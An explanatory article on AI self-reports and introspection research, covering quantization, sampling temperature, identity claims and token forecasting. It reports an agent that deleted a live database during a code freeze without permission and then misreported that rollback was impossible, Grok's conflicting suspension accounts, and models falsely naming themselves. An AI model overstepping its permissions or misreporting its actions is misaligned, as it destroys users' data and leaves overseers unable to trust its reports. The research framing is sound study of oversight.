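# Can AI systems report their own state? Self-reports of settings, faults, limits and actions

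## What self-reports describe and where they can go wrong

A self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own state, limits or actions. Users and engineers often ask an AI system which version it is, whether something has broken, which requests it will refuse, or what it changed in their code overnight. The answers matter most when they concern a safety-relevant component, which is any part or setting whose state affects whether the system behaves safely, such as its instructions, filters or permissions. Checking a self-report requires ground truth, which is the actual state or event as established from another source. Most research on self-reports concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, and the agents that companies build on them.

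In a widely reported failure in July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands, from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to working systems. SaaStr, the software community that Lemkin founded, counted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles in the database. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it reported that it had run commands without permission. It also reported that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions", but Lemkin recovered the data.

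Rollback did cover databases, according to the Replit quick-start guide that The Stack quoted. Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation on backups only after the incident, so missing information is enough to explain the agent's false statement about rollback. SaaStr, however, also alleges an attempt to conceal the deletion, and outsiders cannot settle the point because Lemkin did not post the full sequence of prompts. Lemkin could check some of the agent's replies by looking for the missing records and trying the rollback, but he could not test its explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results.

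A month later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users conflicting explanations of its brief suspension from the social network X. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok gave as reasons its statements about Gaza, technical bugs and rules on hateful conduct, and Gizmodo quotes a reply in which Grok denied any suspension. X gave no official reason, and Musk wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

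### The model and the system around it

A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights normally don't change when the model is in use. The activations do change from one text to the next. They are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, from the weights and the text in front of it. The computation ends with a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

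Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It either changes the model's weights or leaves them unchanged and adds a small extra set, called an adapter. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's first message, for example to set a tone or list forbidden subjects. It doesn't change the weights. The model processes it along with the rest of its context, which is the text available to it at that moment.

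There is some dispute about where the model ends and the larger system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found the boundary blurred in many of them. They propose defining a model as the trained weights plus the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, an adapter is part of the model, while the system prompt, the temperature and any database the system fetches documents from are not. Activations are also excluded from the model, since they disappear once the computation is over. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are a borderline case, because some are hand-written rules and others are trained networks with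 their own weights. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, likewise treats models as essential components of systems, but not as systems on their own.

An agent also has tools that run commands, permissions that determine which commands work, and logs that record what ran. The model receives information about these only if the system copies it into the model's context. In the Replit case, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, while rollback was a feature of Replit's platform.

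Serious faults can occur entirely outside a model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers meant for much longer texts, affecting 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, and could remove the most probable next token from the candidates. Users noticed the problems first because the company's own evaluations had missed them.

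Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On 4 March Anthropic cut its default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a faulty change to how idle sessions discard old reasoning. Users complained for weeks about a decline in quality, but the model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). When a user asks Claude Code whether it is working properly, the model is answering a question about the whole system.

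### Settings, faults, limits and actions

How to check a self-report depends on what it describes. A report of a setting, such as "my reasoning effort is medium", describes how someone has configured the system, and an engineer can compare it with a configuration file. A report of a fault concerns damage or malfunction, such as whether compression has degraded the model. Engineers can check it against what they know they did to the model or what they find when they investigate.

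"I will not write working malware" is a report of a limit. No file can confirm it, so checking it means making the request, preferably many times and in many wordings. A report of an action, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", can be checked against a log, provided that the tools wrote the log and the agent did not. Lemkin's agent reported both an action (the deletion) and a limit (no rollback). It was right about the deletion and wrong about the rollback.

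These four categories overlap. A refusal may come from a habit the model learned in training or from a filter that someone switched on, in which case the limit is also a setting. Still, the categories give a rough idea of where the relevant facts are. Settings are mostly outside the model. Actions happen in the environment, and their traces usually appear in the context as tool output. Limits are partly in the weights, and faults can be anywhere.

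### Four sources of an answer

A user might ask a model, "Are you running at reduced precision?" Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. The question has a definite answer, and whoever loaded the model knows it. The model could reach an answer in several ways.

A model could base its report on text in the context. If the system prompt contains the line "this deployment uses 4-bit weights", the model can repeat it. The report is only as accurate as that text. If an operator swaps in the 16-bit copy and forgets to edit the prompt, the model will give a fluent but wrong answer.

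With nothing useful in the context, the model may fall back on facts memorised in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Memorised facts are an unreliable source for numerical precision, and more training data can't fix this, because quantization usually comes after training. Whatever the weights have stored about precision therefore describes the original model, or models in general. The original and its 4-bit copy will tend to give the same answer, which can be right for only one of them.

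A model can also infer its own state from its output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a case in which a model writes a passage, reasons about it in further text, and then estimates its own temperature setting. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Anyone who reads the passage has the same evidence, so *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgement of a different model given the same prompt and sentence.

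A model's output gives very little evidence of whether the model is running at reduced precision. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) collected answers from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of several models and fed the answers back into the 16-bit original. They then trained a classifier on the resulting activations to identify which copy had written each answer. Its accuracy stayed just below 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

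The remaining possible source is a signal in the activations, the numbers a model computes using its weights. Rounding the weights changes these numbers, so a quantized copy differs internally from the original even when both produce the same words. Izawa and colleagues gave the copies identical questions and trained a linear classifier, which does little more than take weighted sums, on their activations. Just after the first quantized layer, the classifier identified the precision almost perfectly. For a self-report to use this signal, the model's own later layers would have to detect it and express the result in words. Activations can influence reports in at least some cases. Lindsey added activation patterns for known concepts to Claude models and found that the models sometimes reported the addition and named the concept, though the ability was "highly unreliable".

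All of these routes can produce the same sentence, "Yes, I am running at 4 bits", so the sentence alone doesn't show which route produced it. An experimenter can narrow down the possibilities by giving the original model and its 4-bit copy the same prompt, with no mention of precision, and asking for a one-word answer so that neither has earlier output to draw on. If the answers differ consistently, the altered weights and activations must be the cause.

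Even that does not prove that the model has recognised its condition. Izawa and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often at 4 bits, while other models they tested barely changed. They attributed the increase to a general loss of performance, which changes a model's answers to many questions, including questions about damage.

### Four points of failure

Sometimes the model doesn't have the information it would need to answer correctly. The Replit agent lacked the documentation on rollback. A Claude model on the wrong server in August 2025 would not ordinarily have had any text in its context identifying the server, and nothing suggests that Grok had access to X's reasons for the suspension. A language model in this position still produces an answer, usually a confabulation, which is a plausible account given without access to the facts it describes. Training for greater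 honesty would at best change the false answer to "I don't know". For the model to answer correctly, someone has to supply the facts, as Replit did when it gave its agent the documentation.

In other cases the information is present inside the model but does not reach its answer. Researchers call the step that carries it there the readout. The precision experiments are the clearest example, because a simple classifier could recover information from the activations that the models did not report. Readout can also be partial. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines numeric self-reports, in which a model rates one of its internal states on a scale. When the researchers pushed the activations in a chosen emotional direction, the ratings moved as expected. But a rating often matched the researchers' internal measure of some other state better than their measure of the state the model was asked about. Such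 ratings respond to something inside the model, but readers who treat them as measurements of the named state will often be misled.

A model may also have access to the right information but omit it from its answer or soften it. An operator can instruct a model to keep its system prompt confidential, and fine-tuning can teach it to avoid whole subjects. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in exercises about their internal states, and that variants trained against refusing did better. The variants shared the same base model, which suggests that later training had suppressed reports the model could in principle give. It is hard to tell from outside whether a report was suppressed or the model lacked access to the information, because either can produce the answer "I notice nothing unusual". One test is to change the model's training or incentives. If the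 report then changes, the information was probably available before.

Finally, a report can be true when the model gives it and false when someone relies on it. Claude Code's default reasoning effort was high on 3 March 2026, but it changed the next day and Anthropic didn't restore it until 7 April, so a user relying on a correct report from 3 March would have been wrong in between. Faults can come and go faster. During the compiler bug of 2025, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an accurate report about one answer would have implied little about the following one. In a long session, an agent may also rely on its own outdated reports. If it correctly notes at nine o'clock that it cannot write to a database, and an administrator grants it access at ten, the old note is still in its context at eleven, and the agent may repeat it as a current fact.

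### Measuring accuracy

Suppose an experimenter puts the precision question 100 times to a quantized copy and 100 times to the full-precision original, and gets these (invented) counts:

| Actual state | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 60 hits | 40 misses | 100 |
| Full precision | 30 false alarms | 70 correct rejections | 100 |

A hit is a report of a condition that is there, a miss is a failure to report it, and a false alarm is a report of a condition that is absent. The hit rate in the table is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Neither is informative alone, since a model that answers "yes" every time scores 100% on both. Izawa and colleagues met a version of this problem: their 16-bit models also gave wrong answers about their precision, so the researchers judged the quantized copies by how far their answers moved away from that baseline. (A later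 measure, d′, separates the ability to tell two states apart from a general leaning towards "yes" or "no".)

When a condition is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the "yes" answers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deployments are quantized without the operator's knowledge. At the same two rates, the question will produce 6 hits and 297 false alarms. Only about 2% of the "yes" answers will be correct, although the same reporter was right 65% of the time in the balanced experiment.

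Many detectors output a score instead of a yes or no, so the experimenter must choose a cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate positive from negative cases without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a quantized copy) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For the yes-or-no answers in the table, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The quantized copy scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the two tie with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The AUROC is therefore 0.42 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.65.

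A reporter is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. If the model in the table had attached "90% sure" to each of its 90 "yes" answers, it would have been overconfident, because only 60 of them (67%) were correct. A well-calibrated reporter can still be useless for finding faults. A model that put the chance of quantization at 50% on all 200 trials would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

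## What counts as introspective access

Psychologists documented confabulation in people long before modern chatbots existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, though Nisbett and Wilson concede that some perhaps did so to avoid looking foolish.

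Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by looking back at the process that produced it. The knit of a stocking is a more plausible cause than its place on a table. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, rated her on four qualities, and said how far details such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence the ratings. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about the ratings of intelligence, but the participants' reports did not predict the real effects on the other three qualities.

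Even the accurate reports about intelligence are not evidence of inner access, because outsiders did just as well. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can say from a general description of the situation. They also cautioned that their studies don't show that people can never report accurately on their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes sceptical readings of the stockings case, arguing that they mistake what introspection is supposed to be about.

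A language model can misdescribe its own arithmetic in much the same way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum. A parallel path worked out the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

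The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. Anyone who has been to school could have given the same explanation without seeing the model. This is a single example, though, and the tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the model. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the model's addition may involve more than these two paths.

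### Rival definitions

The model's account of carrying the 1 is false, so it is not introspective under any current definition. The definitions differ on which true reports count as introspective.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* offers the most permissive definition. Under this "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The paper uses "internal" rather than "mental" to avoid implying consciousness. It does not count a Gemini model's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no means of doing that, and the description most likely came from human writers' accounts in the training data. The paper does count a model's guess at its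 own temperature setting based on a passage it wrote, because the setting shaped the passage and the passage shaped the guess.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects to the lightweight definition with a thought experiment. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so this counts as introspection under the definition, even though anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

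One proposed definition of introspection requires privileged access, meaning an advantage over outside observers. A process counts as introspection if it reveals an AI's internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less. It need not be perfectly reliable. Guessing the temperature setting from a passage fails, since outsiders can do it too. A model that could read its temperature from internal signals would pass if an outsider needed a probe that used more computation to recover the same information. The authors acknowledge that a model with a shortcut to the value of one neuron would also pass, and they suggest excluding such low-level states.

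Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, also compare the model with an outsider, but they specify what the outsider knows. On their definition, a model M1 has introspective access to a fact F if two conditions hold:

1. Asked about F, M1 gives the right answer.
2. A stronger language model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

"I am GPT-4o" usually won't count as introspective, even when true, because the name is probably in the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on the model's training. If that training included many corrections of its multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them. If it didn't, the report could be introspective. The definition excludes certain sources of F but doesn't specify how M1 must arrive at it. Whether F counts also depends on M2. If a better M2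 can derive F from the same data, F is no longer introspective, even though M1 hasn't changed.

Lindsey, by contrast, sets conditions on how the model's internal state leads to its description of that state. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. The state's influence on the description must also be internal, so it can't run through text the model has already produced. This last condition excludes the temperature guess, and also cases where a model has to see its own strange replies before it realises that someone has manipulated it.

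Lindsey's remaining criterion is a metacognitive representation: the model must register the state as its own, not just put it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulated neurons then cause it to add "love". The sentence is true, but the model registered nothing about itself before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought, since a push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". This evidence is indirect, and Lindsey lists the lack of a direct demonstration as an important limitation. The paper claims only a "functional" awareness and takes no position on human-like self-awareness.

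### Hidden states and second-order processes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set the highest bar. They start from a condition on the task. Let t be the text the model receives, h(t) the hidden states (the activations it computes from that text), and y the label it has to report. The mutual information I(a; b) measures, in bits, how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. A task tests privileged access only if

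- I(t; y) is low, so the label is hard to predict from the text, and
- I(h(t); y) is high, so the label is easy to predict from the hidden states.

Labelling film reviews as positive or negative fails the condition, because anyone can read the review. Asking a model about its numerical precision meets it, because if an experimenter puts the same question equally often to a 16-bit original and its 4-bit copy, the text is identical each time and I(t; y) is zero. The precision label carries one bit, and the hidden states contain nearly all of it, since the classifier that Izawa and colleagues trained on them identified the precision almost perfectly.

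The condition makes sense for an observer who has the text but not the weights. When the weights are fixed, the hidden states are a function of the text, and so is any label computed from them. An observer with the text, the weights and enough computing power could therefore always work out the label. Singh and colleagues likewise say that hidden states can't contain facts about the text that the text lacks, but do contain information about how this particular model processes it.

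Some apparent evidence of introspection fails even this condition. Ji-An and colleagues gave a Llama model sentences about acceptable and unacceptable actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. It did much better than chance, but the labels largely matched whether the action was wrong, which can be judged from the sentence alone. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong labels before choosing which direction in the activations to measure. The labels computed from that direction still depended on the activations but no longer on the sentence's meaning, and accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. This removes the original reason for thinking that the model had introspective access, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks it, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to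 learn from a few hundred examples.

Singh and colleagues call their condition necessary but not sufficient. A language model does everything by computing on hidden states. When it classifies a review, it uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. A label that outsiders can't predict may need only the same ordinary processing. Outsiders can't see the hidden states, so their failure to predict the label doesn't establish that the model is introspecting.

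Singh and colleagues also require a second-order process, a computation that takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. Evidence from people suggests that such monitoring is separate from the thinking it monitors. Two people can be equally good at a task even though one is much better at recognising their own mistakes, and disrupting certain prefrontal regions of the brain can impair people's confidence judgements without affecting their answers. The equivalent evidence for a model would be an intervention that disrupts its reports about a behaviour without changing the behaviour. Singh and colleagues argue that questioning a model, however extensively, cannot provide this evidence, because the claim is about mechanism. They accept that some philosophers define introspection more loosely, for instance as making inferences about oneself in the way one does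 about other people. Their requirement is meant for claims that a system has a dedicated inner monitor.

Suppose a model correctly reports that it is running at 4-bit precision. The answer might come from its system prompt, if a script that inspects the loaded weights wrote the precision there. It could also be an inference from flaws in the model's earlier text, or come from a signal in its activations.

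| Definition | Read it in the prompt | Inferred it from its own text | Picked up a signal in its activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight causal link | Yes, taken literally | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage over outsiders at equal or lower cost | No | No | Yes, if no outsider can do as well as cheaply |
| Binder and colleagues | No, since M2 could read it too | No, since M2 could infer it too | Yes |
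| Lindsey | No | No | Yes, if the model registers the state as its own |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | Only with evidence of a second-order mechanism |

### Tests against other models

Binder and colleagues tested for introspection by having models predict their own behaviour and each other's. They asked a model to suppose it had received a certain prompt and to state a property of its answer, such as the second character or whether it would favour the short-term option. Then they gave it the actual prompt and compared its answer with the prediction. The model could not reason in writing before predicting. Without fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets it had not seen. They also fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples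 of the first model's behaviour.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% with more training examples. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but the training included no new examples of self-prediction. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

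Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, meaning that a model works out internally what it would answer and then extracts the property it was asked about. That would explain why self-prediction failed on long outputs. A model did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review it would write, or the name of the main character in a story it would write. It presumably can't compose a whole review in the computation behind one token. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The training did not carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone who wants to know how a model would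 answer a short prompt can just run the prompt.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that models such as Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better for reasons unrelated to introspection. It is fairer to compare a model with a near-twin. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training. In one experiment, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability in pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and separately asked the model which was better. If a model has introspective access to its knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

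They found no such effect. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. The models can't have misunderstood the questions, because they answered most of them correctly. Yet their answers and their probabilities often favoured different sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

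The two studies are compatible because Song and colleagues looked for access that appears without training, while Binder and colleagues trained for it. Some of the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4o may still come from differences between the two model families. Such differences are a harder explanation to defend for the experiment with changed behaviour, because GPT-4o before and after the extra fine-tuning are closely related models, and the predictions tracked the newer version's behaviour. At most, then, the 2024 models could learn a narrow kind of access to their own short answers.

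### The objection from the missing subject

Some philosophers think no experiment of this kind could establish introspection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that self-knowledge requires a subject who persists throughout the introspection, and that language models have no such subject. Even Derek Parfit, who doubted that a self exists beyond a person's experiences, held that a person persists only if the right causal connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs, link earlier stages to later ones. In a chatbot, the main connection is the written record of the conversation, which the software feeds back in at every step, and different data centres may handle different steps. Zakharova compares a model's talk about its inner life to the diary of a fictional character, which may be full of introspection that the character never did.

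A functionalist can reply that the subject need only exist for a moment. A single pass of computation might contain both a state and a representation of that state. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection by its function, so that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. This definition requires neither a lasting self nor consciousness.

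Zakharova replies that someone who feels hungry can be wrong about the feeling but can't sensibly wonder whether somebody else is the hungry one. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a passage of text has no such guarantee that the temperature is its own, since another model could have written the passage. Zakharova also argues that the functional definition makes introspection trivial, because a network of thermostats monitors itself and acts on the result too. Its states are not mental, but the mechanism could be the same.

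The misidentification point is a good objection to the temperature case. It is weaker against a report that meets Lindsey's internality criterion, because a signal in a model's own activations, unlike a passage of text, would not normally come from another model. The persistence argument bears on whether a model has self-knowledge in the sense that people do. It makes little difference to whether the model can correctly report a missing filter or a damaged layer, because engineers can identify the system the report is about without deciding whether that system contains a subject.

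### Which definition an overseer needs

An overseer mostly wants to know whether a report is true, and a true report can be useful without being introspective. Like the thermometer, the script that inspects the weights and writes the precision into the system prompt gives the model no insight into itself, but it is a far better basis for a report than anything the models in Izawa and colleagues' tests could detect on their own. Similarly, an agent that checks the log before saying which files it changed is more useful than one that answers from a general impression. The overseer could also read the script's output or the log directly, and the self-report would then only be a convenience.

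How a system arrives at a self-report matters more when the overseer has no other source of information about the system's state. The report must then at least be grounded, meaning that it depends on the state it describes. If a report would be the same whether or not a fault had occurred, it can't warn anyone of the fault, however often it has been right. Past accuracy is weak evidence of grounding, because a memorised fact stays accurate only until someone alters the system. A better test is to change the state deliberately and see whether the report changes with it.

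An overseer can judge whether asking the model is worthwhile by comparing it with outsiders who use the same amount of computation, but the result depends on what access the overseer has. The developer can see the activations and may be able to run a simple classifier on them with less computation than a written answer takes, in which case the model's report adds nothing. A customer who uses the same model over the internet can't see the activations, so the report may be the best evidence available.

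For many purposes, an overseer does not need a model to have a second-order process, just as people rely on smoke alarms that have no representation of fire. But if a model had a monitor that ran on separate circuits, damage to its ordinary processing would not necessarily damage its reports. Without evidence of such a separation, an overseer must allow that a serious fault may also distort the model's report of it.

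## Reports of operating settings and outside safeguards

Reports of settings are easy to check, but they are hard for a model to get right because most settings belong to software that runs before or after the model's computation.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature comes into play only after the model has finished computing. For each possible next token i, the model outputs a score z(i). The software divides every score by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

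p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Suppose only three words are possible, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the text is more predictable. Raising it to 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%, so unusual words appear more often.

For a given prompt, the model's activations before the first word of a reply are the same at every temperature. At that point, the model can report the temperature correctly only by luck or from text in its context. As the reply continues, the model has some evidence, because it processes the words already drawn and the temperature influenced which words those were.

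*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes two ways of asking Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 about its temperature, a setting that can range from 0 to 2. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, the model usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. It did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge the temperature from that sentence. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW", and at 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". These examples were illustrations, and the researchers note that the model's judgement was not always accurate.

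*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* measured this in four newer models from OpenAI and Google. The prompts asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and some specified that it be factual or crazy. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, even when the real setting was the opposite.

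The researchers then took the sentences written at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above, and asked all four models to judge the temperature at which each was written. The models were no more accurate on their own sentences than on other models' sentences, and no better than chance on either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes from these results that the reports follow the style of the text and not the setting. However introspection is defined, an overseer has little reason to trust such a report, because it is usually no better than a guess.

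The newer models may have had a harder task. The original researchers picked Gemini Pro 1.0 because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's did, and Gemini Pro 1.0 was no longer available for the second study. One sentence is very little evidence of a model's temperature. Running the same prompt fifty times and comparing the answers would give much more, but anyone with access to the model can do that without a self-report.

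### Identity and version

A model can get its name from training, if the developer included examples that state it, or from the system prompt. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, show how much the system prompt can matter. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and had it write one of two model names next to each. On the public website, 90% of its choices favoured GPT over Claude. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, 51% did. The researchers suspected that the website's system prompt told the model it was ChatGPT and that the API version lacked this line. Adding such a line restored the preference, and a line telling the model that it was Claude reversed it. When asked leading questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" through the API, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that they were Claude 2.0.

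Models do better with a neutral question. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right model family every time. The tenth, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, named the right family in half its answers and called itself Claude in the rest.

A model's exact version is harder for it to report, because most of its training text predates its release. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that "gpt-5" could not be a real model because OpenAI had not released it yet. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models from 2024 about their identity, 500 times each. The answers gave the family and developer but no other details. When they asked directly about the number of weights or the numerical precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were correct.

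Models still commonly misidentified themselves in 2026. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to provoke such errors in 16 models with indirect prompts, such as asking the model to complete a museum label about its own origins. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0 to 82%, and the false claims mostly named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers designed the prompts to cause mistakes and another AI model did all the scoring, so these rates don't show how often models make such errors in everyday use. The rate was much lower for newer versions, falling from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for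 Qwen3.6-Plus.

These errors most likely come from training text about or by other models. If a model's training text includes many replies that begin "I am ChatGPT", it may answer the same way. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) argues that a model tends to fall back on such patterns unless its developer trains it to distinguish itself from other models. Some developers also deliberately train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and those answers may contain the other model's name. But a wrong name doesn't prove distillation, because ordinary web pages or confabulation could also produce it. Krishna and Jain describe their evidence as only correlational.

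Models can't make up for this by recognising their own writing. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues showed each of the ten models passages by all ten and a list of the candidates. The models picked the right author about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. They attributed 94% of the shorter passages and 98% of the longer ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them.

Outsiders can identify models far better with the right method. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Parikh's program identifies an unknown model by finding which model was most likely to have given those answers. With forty answers, it picked the exact model 92.5% of the time.

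Parikh used the method to check 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to companies hosting open models. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4, and the model named itself Gemma 4 when asked, so its self-report was more accurate than the label. A dishonest seller could easily have prevented the model from identifying itself correctly. Tian tested cheap models that a reseller might substitute for an expensive one, and a system prompt made every one of them claim to be the expensive model.

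### Token use and budgets

Providers count tokens for billing, so there is a correct figure for how many an agent has used. The model receives that figure only if the software copies it into the context. No record shows how many more tokens a task will need, so the agent has to estimate this by forecasting its own behaviour.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested models' forecasts of their own token use on 500 real software problems. Eight models worked as coding agents, and each could inspect the code before estimating. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between problems (0.39 squared). All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens.

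An agent can easily underestimate its input tokens because its software sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million input tokens. An agent that reports the length of the history as its input total will be too low by a factor of about 25.

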